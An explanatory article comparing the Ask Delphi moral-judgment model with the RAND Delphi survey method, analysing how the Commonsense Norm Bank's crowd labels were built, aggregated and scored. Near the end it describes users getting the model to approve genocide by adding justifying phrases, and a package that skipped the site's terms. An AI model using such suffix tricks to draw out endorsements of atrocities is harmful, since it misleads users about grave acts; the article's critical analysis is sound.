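# The Ask Delphi Model and the Delphi Method: Crowd Moral Labels Compared with Expert Consensus

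## Two things called Delphi

The name Delphi refers to two unrelated ways of getting one answer from many people's opinions. The Delphi model is a neural network that the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, put online in October 2021. Anyone could enter a moral question or describe an act on a public website called Ask Delphi, and the network returned a judgment of a few words. The Delphi method is a survey procedure developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California with close ties to the US Air Force. An organiser puts the same questions to a panel of experts several times and, between rounds, shows them a summary of the group's answers.

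*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. A few added words can change its output. In the paper's samples, the model returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which tested the model through its public interface, reports that the website gave a category along with the phrase. The model learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank (Norm Bank), a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments by online workers. No person reads a question before the model answers it, whereas in a Delphi-method study people do all the judging and may spend several rounds on a single question.

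### Where the names come from

Both names come from the oracle at Delphi, the sanctuary where the ancient Greeks believed the god Apollo spoke through a priestess. The Japan Times reported that the Seattle researchers named the model after the oracle, and Nautilus, in *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, gives the same origin.

It is less clear who at RAND chose the name, and later accounts disagree. *Neurological update*, a medical article, credits Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, the two researchers most closely tied to the method. *Our Future History*, from the Institute for the Future, which Helmer co-founded, credits him alone. But McKiernan (2007) dates a "Project Delphi" at RAND to the early 1950s and adds that Helmer and his colleague Nicholas Rescher disliked the Greek imagery. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, wrote only that the procedures had "received the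 name", which he found somewhat misleading because there was little oracular about them. These remarks are some evidence that neither Helmer nor Dalkey chose the name, but they do not identify who did. *Strategic equity compensation*, a paper that uses the method to design pay schemes, traces the basic concept to a researcher named Kaplan at RAND in the 1940s, but it does not say that he named it.

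The Delphi method's starting date is also unclear because the method took shape in stages. Dayé (2018), a historian of the method, writes that its ideas developed at RAND from 1948, while Dalkey dated the decisive addition, repeated rounds with feedback, to 1953.

Even the phrase "Ask Delphi" was used for the survey method six years before the website opened. The paediatric surgeons Raveenthiran and Sarin (2015) ended the title of *When there is Confusion and Conflicts* with "Ask Delphi!", recommending the method to colleagues who could not settle clinical disputes from the available evidence.

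### The Delphi method in outline

Four features define the Delphi method. Dalkey counted three because he treated repetition and feedback as one; *Ideometrics*, a paper on ways of generating and ranking ideas, lists the two separately.

- Anonymity: panellists answer in private and do not learn who gave which answer, so that a senior or talkative member cannot carry the group.
- Repeated rounds: the panel answers the same questions at least twice, and anyone may revise.
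- Controlled feedback: between rounds the organiser returns a summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons, and filters out the irrelevant talk that fills a meeting.
- A statistical summary: the group's answer is a figure computed from everyone's final answers, usually the median, so that each member's opinion counts in it.

RAND took the first of these literally. *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, published by INFORMS, reproduces an archive photograph of participants sitting in separate cubicles.

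*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes a typical exercise. In the first questionnaire, panellists estimate numbers, such as the year by which some technology will exist. The organiser works out the median and the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers), sends both to the panel and invites revisions. In later rounds, panellists whose answers are still far from the median have to justify them. The organiser circulates a summary of these justifications, collects and circulates counter-arguments, and asks for new estimates. This gives the rest of the panel a chance to learn from any information that panellists with outlying answers may have.

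Dalkey wrote that the Delphi method made no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinion in the last round was the normal outcome. Present-day users often want consensus. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that helps a hand-picked group of experts develop a consensus, which is then "used as a form of evidence". This change matters for ethics because the word "consensus" can hide how much disagreement was left, whereas a median reported with a wide spread shows that the panel disagreed.

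The four features do not include expertise. Dalkey expected organisers to use the method with experts or especially knowledgeable people, but the procedure does not require them, and he ran his own 1968 experiments on university students.

### How a crowd label comes about

A crowdworker does small tasks for pay on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the tasks relevant to the Delphi model, the worker reads a short description of an act or situation and judges it, for example as rude or okay. That judgment is a label, an answer attached to an item as an example for a program to learn from. A label is one-shot if the worker gives it once, without seeing other people's answers or reasons and without a chance to revise it.

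An organiser who has several one-shot labels for the same item can combine them into a one-round average by taking their mean, median or majority answer. The literature on the Delphi method calls this a "staticized group".

In an invented example, five people rate how acceptable it is to read a partner's private messages, from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (clearly fine), and they answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The mean is 2.6 and the median is 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "wrong", the majority label is "wrong". Crowd labeling ends there. Someone running the Delphi method would report the median and the middle range, from 2 to 3, to all five people and ask the two outside that range to explain their answers. Perhaps the person who answered 5 was thinking of a partner who had gone missing. The others would read that reason, and everyone would answer again. Some might raise their ratings, the person who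 answered 5 might concede that the question was not about that case, or nobody might change their answer. In any of these cases, all five would have considered that reason before giving their second answers.

A one-round average can still be useful. Dalkey gave a simple argument for using the median in 1969, which applies only to questions with a true numerical answer because it depends on each answer's distance from the truth. If the truth lies above the median, at least half of the answers are at or below the median, so they are at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. The median is therefore at least as close to the truth as at least half of the answers, and a decision-maker who cannot tell the better judges from the worse ones does well to use it. For this reason, Dalkey objected to calling such pooling "mere". He wanted to find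 out whether rounds and feedback add anything to it.

Crowd labelling has a form of two of the Delphi method's four features, anonymity and statistical aggregation. Crowdworkers do not sit in a room together, so nobody dominates the others, although they also have no exchange that anonymity could protect. Their answers are aggregated whenever somebody averages the labels. Crowd labelling lacks the other two features, repeated rounds and controlled feedback. GeekWire, in *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, reported that trained crowdworkers created the Norm Bank's examples and that crowdworkers later vetted them. This vetting is the closest step to a second round, and it can catch careless answers, but the first worker does not receive an objection and a request to reply.

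The model then adds a step with no counterpart in the Delphi method. When someone enters a sentence that no worker ever saw, the model predicts its label from the labels of other sentences, rather than averaging people's answers to that sentence. Nautilus found that the model labeled "becoming a robot" as "bad" and "becoming a cyborg" as "acceptable". These labels don't show that a group of people compared the two and preferred the cyborg.

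A crowd label and a Delphi consensus differ in both who answers and how they answer. Jiang and colleagues report that the crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank were primarily educated, white and American, whereas a Delphi panel usually consists of people chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The people and the procedure can be varied separately, since an organiser could in principle ask experts once or take crowdworkers through three rounds. If a panel's answer looks better than a crowd's, the difference may be due to the panellists or to the procedure, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

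### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim is about what people judge to be right or wrong, while a normative claim is about what is right or wrong. "Most of these crowdworkers call it wrong to read a partner's messages" is descriptive, and a second survey could refute it. A survey alone could not refute the normative claim "It is wrong to read a partner's messages", because a majority can be mistaken.

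The model's developers present their work as descriptive. The preprint by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, describes the model as trained on descriptive ethical judgments, and in 2025 the group wrote that it released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it. But a visitor to the website read "it's wrong", with no mention of the people whose answers the phrase was meant to predict. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to the project, argues that a moral judgment by its nature prescribes how things ought to be, so a system that produces such judgments cannot avoid being normative.

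The distinction also applies to panels, where it is easier to forget. "Eighteen of twenty ethicists agreed that the practice is permissible" is a descriptive claim too. Concluding from it that the practice is permissible requires a further premise, perhaps that informed people who have weighed one another's reasons tend to judge such matters well. Drawing a moral conclusion from a crowd label requires a different premise, perhaps that many people's first reactions to a short description are reliable. A person could accept either premise and reject the other.

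### Two mistakes that the shared name invites

Someone who knows the Delphi method from medicine or policy could mistake the model's label of "acceptable" for a consensus that specialists had reached over several rounds of debate. The name could also make readers who remember the website for its bad answers trust a clinical guideline less when they see "a Delphi study" in its methods section.

Neither mistake appears to have a documented case, so the evidence supports calling both risks but not calling either common. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* comes closest to describing the first, raising the concern that ordinary users might grant moral authority to a "hyperbolically named moral oracle". That concern is about the Greek oracle, though, and applies even to users who have never heard of RAND. People do blur the distinction between one-shot polling and the Delphi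 method even where the model isn't involved. In *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, Mukherjee, a marketing professor, calls the audience poll on the Indian quiz show *Kaun Banega Crorepati* "a one-round Delphi exercise". The audience votes once and hears no reasons, so the result is a one-round average, but a casual reader could understandably miss the difference.

The second mistake is to treat a faulty answer from the network as evidence about the Delphi method, when the two share no step. There may still be good grounds for doubting a particular Delphi study, but a sceptic has to find them in that study. Raveenthiran and Sarin, who recommend the method, call its track record mixed and warn that a facilitator can steer a panel towards a predetermined goal while appearing to consult it.

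By 1967 Dalkey could say that, when answers could be checked, a Delphi panel's median moved towards the truth from round to round more often than not. When they could not be checked, he claimed only that opinions converged. The answers to moral questions cannot be looked up, so a panel that converges on one may or may not be getting closer to the truth. If a crowd and a panel each judge whether a doctor may withhold a grim prognosis from a patient, what can we conclude from the crowd's label, and what, if anything, does the panel's consensus add?

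## The Commonsense Norm Bank and the model trained on it

Most of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples come originally from 137 crowdworkers, and most of the labels appear to record one person's view. According to Jiang and colleagues' preprint (revised in 2022), the developers compiled the Norm Bank from five existing datasets, keeping the crowdworkers' judgments and rewording the descriptions to get more examples. Any averaging of opinions would happen later, when training fits a single network, the Delphi model, to all of these labels.

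### From a post to a training example

The largest of the five datasets is Social Chemistry, a collection of social rules from 2020. It draws on short descriptions of everyday situations from two Reddit forums, a corpus of very short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. On one of the forums, "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers wrote "rules of thumb" about these situations, each made up of a judgment and an action. One example in the preprint pairs "it's rude" with "running the blender at 5am".

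The preprint does not specify which situation prompted this rule, so suppose it was a Reddit post by someone who makes a smoothie before an early shift while a flatmate sleeps next door. The worker had to write a rule relevant to the post, not vote on whether its author was in the wrong. Another worker could write "it's okay to make breakfast in your own kitchen" for the same post. The two rules favor different conclusions, even though the workers did not give different answers to the same question. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations, or nearly three for each.

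The dataset also classifies each rule under 12 attributes, such as its legality and the cultural pressure behind it. One attribute sorts the action as good, bad or discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the person. The developers of the Delphi model used this attribute as the class label and the words "it's rude" as the phrase label. Templates then turned the rule into several examples, roughly as follows (the smoothie is invented):

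| Form | Text that the network reads | Phrase label |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Running the blender at 5am | It's rude |
| Action as a question | Is running the blender at 5am okay? | It's rude |
| Action in its situation | Running the blender at 5am, when making a smoothie before an early shift | It's rude |
| Action in its situation, as a question | Is running the blender at 5am okay, when making a smoothie before an early shift? | It's rude |
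| Rule | It's rude to run the blender at 5am | Yes, it's rude |
| Reversed rule | It's okay to run the blender at 5am | No, it's rude |

The developers also varied the grammar, for instance by changing "eating pizza" to "ate pizza", to make the network less sensitive to small differences in form.

A program made the reversed rule by replacing the judgment with an opposite one, on the reasonable assumption that somebody who calls an act rude would not also call it okay. No worker wrote or rejected the reversed rule. The "yes" in the fifth row means only that a worker wrote the rule. Nobody asked society or a second worker whether they agreed, although the preprint describes the yes/no task as predicting whether "general society" agrees with a statement.

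### What the 1.7 million examples consist of

The 2022 version of the preprint breaks the Norm Bank down by source. Free-form examples describe an act and have a short phrase as their answer, yes/no examples state a rule, and comparisons present two situations, with the more acceptable one as the answer. The shares are calculated from the preprint's counts.

| Source | Type | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
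| Social Chemistry | Free-form | 971,620 | 58.2% |
| Social Chemistry | Yes/no | 477,514 | 28.6% |
| Moral Stories | Free-form | 144,000 | 8.6% |
| Scruples | Comparison | 28,296 | 1.7% |
| Social Bias Frames | Free-form | 28,242 | 1.7% |
| ETHICS | Free-form | 20,948 | 1.3% |
| Total | | 1,670,620 | |

Social Chemistry therefore supplies about 87% of the Norm Bank. The number of separate items can be estimated from the number of wordings each source uses. If each Social Chemistry action appears in the four free-form wordings shown above, there are 242,905 actions. Moral Stories uses six wordings, which gives 24,000 actions. Social Bias Frames and ETHICS each use two, which gives 14,121 posts for the first and 10,474 scenarios for the second. On that estimate, the 1.64 million free-form and yes/no examples come from about 291,500 items. The counts for the training, validation and test sets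 also divide evenly by the number of wordings, which somewhat supports the estimate. It also suggests that all wordings of an item stayed in the same set, so the developers did not test the network on paraphrases of its training examples.

Jiang and colleagues write that their rewording adds 1.2 million ethical judgments. The added examples probably help the network handle questions, statements and longer descriptions. But the rewording doesn't add any judges, so these examples shouldn't be counted as separate judgments, just as a survey researcher wouldn't count one respondent six times because a question was worded six ways.

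Workers on the smaller datasets did different tasks from those on Social Chemistry. For Moral Stories, crowdworkers received a norm and wrote a short story with one action that follows it and one that breaks it. The developers labelled the first action good and the second bad. The labels therefore record what the writer intended, and nobody had to read and judge the finished action. The norms came from Social Chemistry, so about 95% of the Norm Bank depends directly or indirectly on Social Chemistry's rules.

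ETHICS contains simple scenarios, each with one of two labels. For example, "My brother is in a wheelchair so I got him a skateboard" is labelled wrong. The scenarios were chosen not to divide people, and they leave out dilemmas such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Whether a doctor may withhold a grim prognosis is closer to those dilemmas than to the skateboard example. A network trained mostly on scenarios about flatmates, friends and family would have to answer that question by extending everyday rules about honesty and kindness.

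Social Bias Frames consists of social media posts with notes on whether they are offensive or lewd and which groups they target. The developers put "saying" or "posting" in front of each post and labelled the result bad if the post was offensive. They included the dataset to counter prejudice in the other sources. The label infers whether it is wrong to post something from whether the post is offensive, but the two judgments can differ, for instance when someone quotes an insult to report it.

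The comparisons came from Scruples. The first version of the preprint presented comparison as one of the model's three main functions, but the 2022 version moved it to an appendix because it was not the model's intended use.

The developers also had to supply the answer phrases for ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames. They derived the phrases from the class labels, and for two of the three datasets they did this by sampling from a handmade list. About 193,000 examples, or 12% of the total, have answers such as "it's good" or "it's bad" that no crowdworker chose to describe the act.

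### How many people stand behind a label

Most class labels in Social Chemistry give one person's opinion, not an average of several people's. The dataset has 365,000 sets of attributes for its 292,000 rules, or 1.25 sets per rule. If each set records one worker's answers and every rule has at least one set, there are 73,000 extra sets, so at most 73,000 rules can have two or more. At least 219,000 rules, three-quarters of the total, therefore have exactly one.

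The phrase label depends even more on a single person, because it is part of the rule's text. The person who wrote "it's rude to run the blender at 5am" supplied both the action and the verdict. When a rule has several attribute sets, they might differ, and the preprint's account of its sources does not explain how the developers chose between them. It also does not give the number of judges per item for the other four datasets.

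The Norm Bank holds a very large number of one-shot labels, most of which were not averaged with any others, so "crowd-averaged" is a poor description of them. Dalkey's argument for the median does not help when an item has only one answer, because the label's quality then depends on one worker's judgment on that day.

The number of people is also much smaller than the number of examples suggests. According to a demographic note from Social Chemistry, which the preprint reproduces, 137 workers took part after an extensive qualification process. That averages about 2,100 rules per worker, or more than 10,000 Norm Bank examples after rewording. Some workers probably wrote far more rules than others. If a few prolific workers had strong views about, say, money between friends, their views could make up much of what the network learned on that subject.

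A small pool has some advantages. Workers who pass a qualification process and write thousands of rules are likely to be more careful than casual participants, and they may use words such as "rude" and "wrong" more consistently. But the work of 137 people, however careful, is a different kind of evidence from the opinions of a population.

Jiang and colleagues used more judges per item in some of their later work. They collected five judgments on each of a set of difficult questions that visitors had typed into Ask Delphi, and took the majority answer as correct. They reported results separately for the questions on which all five people agreed and those on which they did not. This procedure at least records which questions were contested, unlike the Norm Bank's single labels.

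Jiang, Hwang and colleagues publish the training and evaluation code in the project's repository, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*. Researchers who want to examine the labels can fill in a form to get the Norm Bank, and they can request the trained model by email.

### Who the workers were

The developers had no direct access to the people who wrote the original judgments, so they copied whatever demographic details the makers of each dataset had published. Three of the five datasets had such details, and the table below shows them, rounded.

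| | Social Chemistry | Social Bias Frames | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| White | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| Black | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Bachelor's degree | 44% | not given | 42% |
| Tie to the United States | 94% had spent 10 or more years there | not given | 98.5% located there |

Social Chemistry, which supplies 87% of the Norm Bank, also has the highest share of white workers. About ten of its 137 workers (7%) were Black, and about five belonged to other non-white groups. Most workers were in their twenties and thirties, 63% had no children, and nearly nine in ten described themselves as middle class or working class. The childless majority may matter because the dataset has many rules about parenting, but the published figures cannot show whether it changed any label. The preprint lists no demographic information for ETHICS or Scruples.

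In the first version of the preprint, the developers said that their sources represented diverse judgments, gathered regardless of age, gender or sociocultural background, but focused on English-speaking cultures of the United States. By 2025, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that their educated, white, American crowd was a limited slice of the population and called for data from a broader, ideally worldwide, population. The figures support the later description, although "educated" is a loose term here. Another 36% of Social Chemistry's workers had some college experience or an associate degree, and the note does not describe the workers as having any training in ethics.

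### How training averages the labels

The developers started from T5-11B, a Google language model that turns one piece of text into another and has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used a version called Unicorn, which already had extra training on commonsense questions, because judging an act often requires knowing what it would cause. They then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank to produce the class label and the phrase for each description. Four passes through the training examples took about 72 hours. The extra commonsense training made little difference to how well the model told bad acts from others. Plain T5 trained in the same way was 93.3% accurate, compared with 93.5% for Delphi.

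Fitting a network to labels produces a kind of average even if nobody computes one beforehand. Suppose that ten people label the same description, "running the blender at 5am", and that six answer "wrong" and four answer "okay". The network assigns a probability *p* to "wrong" and 1 − *p* to "okay". The usual training penalty for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded answer, so the total penalty for the ten labels is

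−6 ln *p* − 4 ln(1 − *p*).

The penalty is smallest where 6/*p* = 4/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6 and an average penalty of about 0.67 per label. A network that gave "wrong" a probability of 0.99 would have a very small penalty on six labels but a large one on the other four, for an average of about 1.85. Training therefore pushes the probability of each answer towards its share of the labels, including when there are more than two possible answers.

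If the network prints its most probable answer, it prints "it's wrong", as it would if all ten people had said "wrong" or if 51 of 100 had. The 6–4 split still exists as a probability inside the network, and a website could display it, but a visitor who reads only the phrase can't tell that four of the ten people disagreed.

The "discretionary" class does not solve this problem, because a worker who chooses it is expressing a moral view, namely that the act is up to the person. Ten workers who all think dyeing one's hair is a private matter would agree on "discretionary". If five workers think eating meat is wrong and five think it is good, they disagree seriously, but none of them has called it discretionary.

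A majority can also split between phrases. If three of the six objectors to the blender say "it's rude", three say "it's wrong", and the other four people say "it's okay", the most common phrase is "it's okay" even though most people object. The class label partly avoids this because "rude" and "wrong" both count as bad, but the class and the phrase may not match. In a sample from the first version of the preprint, the model put wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party in the class "bad" and gave the phrase "it's expected".

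The invented example is a big simplification, because most Social Chemistry rules have one label and the network will seldom be trained on ten people's answers to one description. It is more likely to be trained on one person's answer in up to six wordings, four times each. The averaging happens across similar descriptions. For example, the training data might contain ten rules by different workers about early-morning noises, such as a vacuum cleaner, a drill and a piano, with six critical and four tolerant. When someone asks about a coffee grinder at 5am, which no worker mentioned, the network's answer reflects a mixture of those ten.

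This mixture is less informative than a poll because it does not show whether the ten workers disagree. The tolerant rules may have concerned detached houses and the critical ones thin-walled flats. All ten might then have given the same verdict on the coffee grinder. The network combines answers to questions that it represents similarly, but no person decides which cases are similar, and the output does not list them.

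A network this large can also memorise individual labels, and its answer to a training example would then be close to one worker's opinion. The developers used early stopping, ending training when results on held-out examples no longer improved, which limits memorisation but does not rule it out. The model's answers therefore probably range from something like the majority opinion on similar examples, for common subjects, to something like one person's opinion, for rare ones, and a visitor cannot tell which kind an answer is.

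The network needs surprisingly few examples to reach a high score. In tests with a smaller version of T5, Jiang and colleagues found that training on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 examples, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, while the full dataset gave 93.2%. Including context in the examples also helped. A version trained only on simple descriptions without added context, such as "speaking", used about 7% of the data and reached 87.1%. Another version used a seventh as many examples but included descriptions with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", and reached 89.7%. A large part of the score thus comes from broad regularities that T5 learns quickly, such as that helping is good and stealing is bad. Much of the benefit of the remaining data probably comes from showing how circumstances change a verdict.

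### What the 92.8% score measures

The developers' best-known result is an accuracy of 92.8%. Jiang and colleagues write in their 2025 text that the model's predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers" that often, but their methods section describes a different test, in which crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether the model's phrases for 1,000 randomly sampled examples were plausible. Three people rated each example, and the majority rating counted.

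It is clear from the preprint's numbers that this is where the score comes from. The raters accepted 91.2% of the free-form phrases and 94.3% of the yes/no phrases, for a mean of 92.75%, which rounds to 92.8%. The result in the 2022 table is from the validation set, which the developers also used to decide when to stop training. The test-set figure is 93.0%, so the choice of set makes no practical difference.

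| Measure (validation set) | Free-form | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three raters finds the phrase plausible | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Phrase points the same way as the label | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Correct class, bad against good or discretionary (agree against disagree for yes/no) | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Correct class out of good, discretionary and bad | 80.4% | does not apply |
| Always guessing the commonest of two classes | 66.1% | 50.0% |
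| Always guessing the commonest of three classes | 40.6% | does not apply |

An answer can be plausible without matching the recorded label. For a son marrying his mother, the first version of the preprint lists "it's wrong", "it's disgusting", "it's not done" and "it's illegal" as equally acceptable answers, but a strict comparison with one recorded phrase would reject three of them. Plausibility can also allow opposing judgments. If people are divided over the blender, a fair-minded rater might call both "it's rude" and "it's okay" plausible, and the model would get credit for either.

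The model scored lower with human raters than on the automatic comparisons, which suggests that the raters weren't too generous. For the automatic check, the developers classified about 1,000 phrases as positive or negative and tested whether the model's phrase fell in the same class as the label. It did in 94.6% of free-form examples. The raters may have been stricter because a phrase can be in the right class and still be odd. They may also have rejected some phrases that matched the original worker's label because they disagreed with that worker. The published results can't separate these explanations, since they contain no score for the original labels. If three raters would accept only 93% of those labels, the model is as acceptable as its sources, but if they would accept 99%, it is some way behind.

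The raters' majority vote also removes disagreement for a second time. If 60% of potential raters would accept a phrase, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will accept it about 65% of the time, and it then counts as fully correct whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0. The developers did not collect the raters' age, gender or other characteristics. But the raters came from Mechanical Turk, and if they resembled the original workers, a shared bias would have made a biased phrase look plausible to them.

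On the stricter three-way measure, accuracy was 80.4%, so the model put about one free-form example in five in the wrong class. When the developers merged the "good" and "discretionary" classes, accuracy rose to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of the errors were confusions between those two. The developers defend the merger because the boundary is often unclear. Eating apples is good for you, for instance, but "discretionary" is also a reasonable answer. That defense is fair for apples, but the distinction matters a great deal for questions about charity or organ donation, where people argue over whether an act is admirable, optional or required.

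A program that never judged anything bad would be right about 66.1% of the time in the two-way free-form test, and the model makes about one-fifth as many errors as that program. In the three-way test, the model makes about one-third as many errors as a program that always gave the same answer.

The yes/no results look even better, but many of the examples are easier than they seem. Workers wrote half of the rules, and a program probably produced the other half by reversing the judgments in those same rules. A network can score highly by distinguishing statements people would write, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", from ones they wouldn't, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". This is a real ability, but it falls well short of predicting how a society divides over a disputed rule. The headline score weights the yes/no and free-form results equally,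 although yes/no examples make up less than a third of the data.

The Norm Bank's test examples resemble its training examples, so the developers also wrote 259 new ones by taking simple acts and adding or changing details. The model scored 88.7% on these. It classed mowing the lawn at night as unacceptable, but as acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Jiang and colleagues report that adding a detail always moved the model's verdict in the same direction as people's verdicts, and by the same amount in 74.5% of cases. These results are good evidence that the network does more than look up stored phrases. But because the developers wrote the examples themselves, the results show less about how the model handles questions that strangers would think of.

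There is also some evidence that the training carries over to other tasks. After training on 100 further examples from each of four rounds of a hate-speech dataset, the Delphi model scored 82.3 on a measure that balances false positives and false negatives, against 78.7 for Unicorn and 79.1 for plain T5. With 100 examples from the first round only, it did no better than the other two on that round (86.3, against 86.9 and 86.7) but better on the later, harder rounds. The crowd's labels were evidently useful for more than teaching the rules themselves, whether or not the moral judgments in them were correct.

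### The comparisons with GPT-3 and GPT-4

The first version of the preprint reported 92.1% accuracy for the Delphi model and 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but the two figures measure different things. Crowd raters judged the phrases that the Delphi model produced. For GPT-3, the developers checked which class description had the highest probability after each act and compared that class with the label. The gap suggested that size alone gives a language model little knowledge of moral norms. However, GPT-3 scored lower than always guessing the same class would have, which may be due as much to the set-up as to the model.

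The later figure for GPT-3, 60.2%, has the same problem. It is the mean of 52.3% on free-form examples and 68.1% on yes/no examples, both measured by class matches. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples and had people rate its phrases, it scored 75.2%, and with 30 examples it scored 82.8%. These two results can be compared with the Delphi model's 92.8%. The Delphi model still has a clear advantage of about ten points over the better result, after training on 1.4 million examples rather than seeing 30.

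The developers reported that their model outscored GPT-3 by 16.1 percentage points on the 259 handwritten examples, using the version of GPT-3 given 30 examples for comparison. The version given three examples scored higher, at 75.4%, so the lead over GPT-3's best result was 13.3 points.

The 2025 paper adds two newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without worked examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict human moral judgment. They do not specify in the running text whether people rated these answers or a program compared them with the labels. Either way, GPT-4 without examples scored below GPT-3 with 30 examples, which is hard to explain if the test mainly measures moral understanding. Much of the difference may come from learning how Norm Bank workers express themselves, such as by writing "it's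 okay" rather than "it's good".

A specialised network trained on one group of workers' judgments should do well on a test made from the same group's answers. That is a fair test of the developers' stated aim of predicting those judgments. It is a weak basis for ranking models by moral competence, and because GPT-4 dates from March 2023, the results cannot be used to rank today's models.

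## The public launch of Ask Delphi in 2021

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) opened Ask Delphi on 14 October 2021, the day the developers posted their preprint about the Delphi model. In *Ask Delphi*, a 17 October post on his education blog, Downes (2021) reported that the site had already failed a few times from overload. He found the answers generally good, with some poor ones on trickier questions. In its December newsletter, AI2 (2021) dated the release to November. This is either a mistake or a reference to a later version, since Downes had already used the site in October.

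A link beside each answer let visitors post it to Twitter. Within three days of the launch, Downes had copied a sentence from the site that described the model as "a computational model for descriptive ethics". That wording supported a descriptive reading for anyone who knew the term, but other descriptions suggested a prescriptive one. The first version of the preprint was titled *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, and its abstract opened with the question of what it would take to "teach a machine to behave ethically". The Carnegie Council recalls that the institute initially billed the system as a "moral machine".

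### Disclaimers and new versions

Many visitors tried to get bad answers from the site, and they often succeeded. According to the Carnegie Council, the site added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards a set of terms with three boxes that users had to tick before asking a question. The disclaimer was already up when The Verge reviewed the site in October in *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit to offer dubious moral advice* (2021). It described the site's purpose as studying "the promises and limitations of machine ethics". By version 1.0.4, the terms instead referred to the promises and, "more importantly, the limitations" of modelling people's moral judgments. This aim is more modest and closer to what crowdworkers' labels can support. A further statement, which Nautilus quoted in January 2022, ruled out using the model or the demo for moral advice.

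The developers changed the system as well as the text around it. GeekWire reported that they added several filters to correct the output, and that the institute was adjusting how it reviews new programs before public release. Within days of the launch, The Verge found that the function for comparing two situations had apparently been switched off after producing some particularly offensive answers. In a blog post that the Carnegie Council summarises, the researchers conceded mistakes and said they were surprised at how hard people on the internet would try to expose the model's limits.

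The Carnegie Council's writers argued that the public's treatment of Ask Delphi should not have been a surprise. Some years earlier, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of release because of its racist and sexist tweets, so a research laboratory could have expected the same treatment. They also noted that Tay learned from its conversations with users, while the Delphi model did not. The answers visitors received in October 2021 therefore came from the model as it was when the site opened.

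GeekWire reported 3 million unique queries in the first few weeks, and the revised preprint of July 2022 gives a total of more than 4 million. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are roughly comparable, most of the queries came in those first weeks.

### Whether the site still runs

Ask Delphi probably does not run in its original form. In May 2024 the institute's list of demonstrations, AI2's *Featured Demos*, still included a machine-ethics prototype that appears to be Ask Delphi. Better evidence comes from a small package, written by an outside programmer, that sent questions to the interface behind the website and returned the answers. In July 2024 the package's page, GitHub's *delphi-ai*, described a working tool, with only a warning that the institute could turn the interface off at any time. By July 2025 its entry in a public software library, npm's *delphi-ai*,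 carried a notice that the package was "permanently broken".

Something therefore changed between those two dates. The institute may have closed the demo, or changed the interface and kept a page running. Either could have broken the package, and the site's status in October 2026 is unconfirmed.

The package also let programmers bypass the tick-boxes, which appeared only on the website. A programmer needed three lines of code to get "It's wrong" for "Fighting a mummy", with no terms attached, and could have shown that answer to other users without the terms.

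### What went wrong in the best-known answers

Reporters and users collected dozens of odd verdicts from Ask Delphi, but few of those who published them recorded a version number. The verdicts in The Verge date from October 2021, so they come from version 1.0 or an early revision.

Some answers changed with the wording used for the same act. The model called "having an abortion" okay and "aborting a baby" murder. The Verge guessed that the answers differed because the first phrase is neutral and the second is typical of anti-abortion writing. If so, the model may have worked as intended in a narrow sense, since people who choose the second phrase probably do judge the act more harshly. But the two answers are inconsistent as a view about abortion. A person shown that they had given both would feel some pressure to reconcile them, but the model has no mechanism for comparing its answers.

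A second group of failures came from phrases that sound like justifications. The model condemned genocide when asked about it plainly, but approved of it when users added "if it makes everyone happy". The Verge found that adding these words made the model approve of any immoral activity. The preprint of July 2022 lists a similar failure among the model's limitations: it approved of genocide "if it creates jobs". By then the developers had known about the first phrase for months. A filter can easily catch that phrase, but users can make up endless others.

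The weakness probably comes from something the model does well. It learned from its examples that circumstances can excuse an act, so it judged killing a bear to save a child acceptable. Happiness and jobs are good reasons for most of the things people ask about, but they don't justify genocide. Recognizing this requires weighing the size of the benefit against the gravity of the act, and a network can score well on everyday examples without learning to do that. Added wording could also make a harmless act look bad. When users added "without apologizing" to "making pancakes", the model called it rude, apparently because people mostly mention a missing apology when someone owes one.

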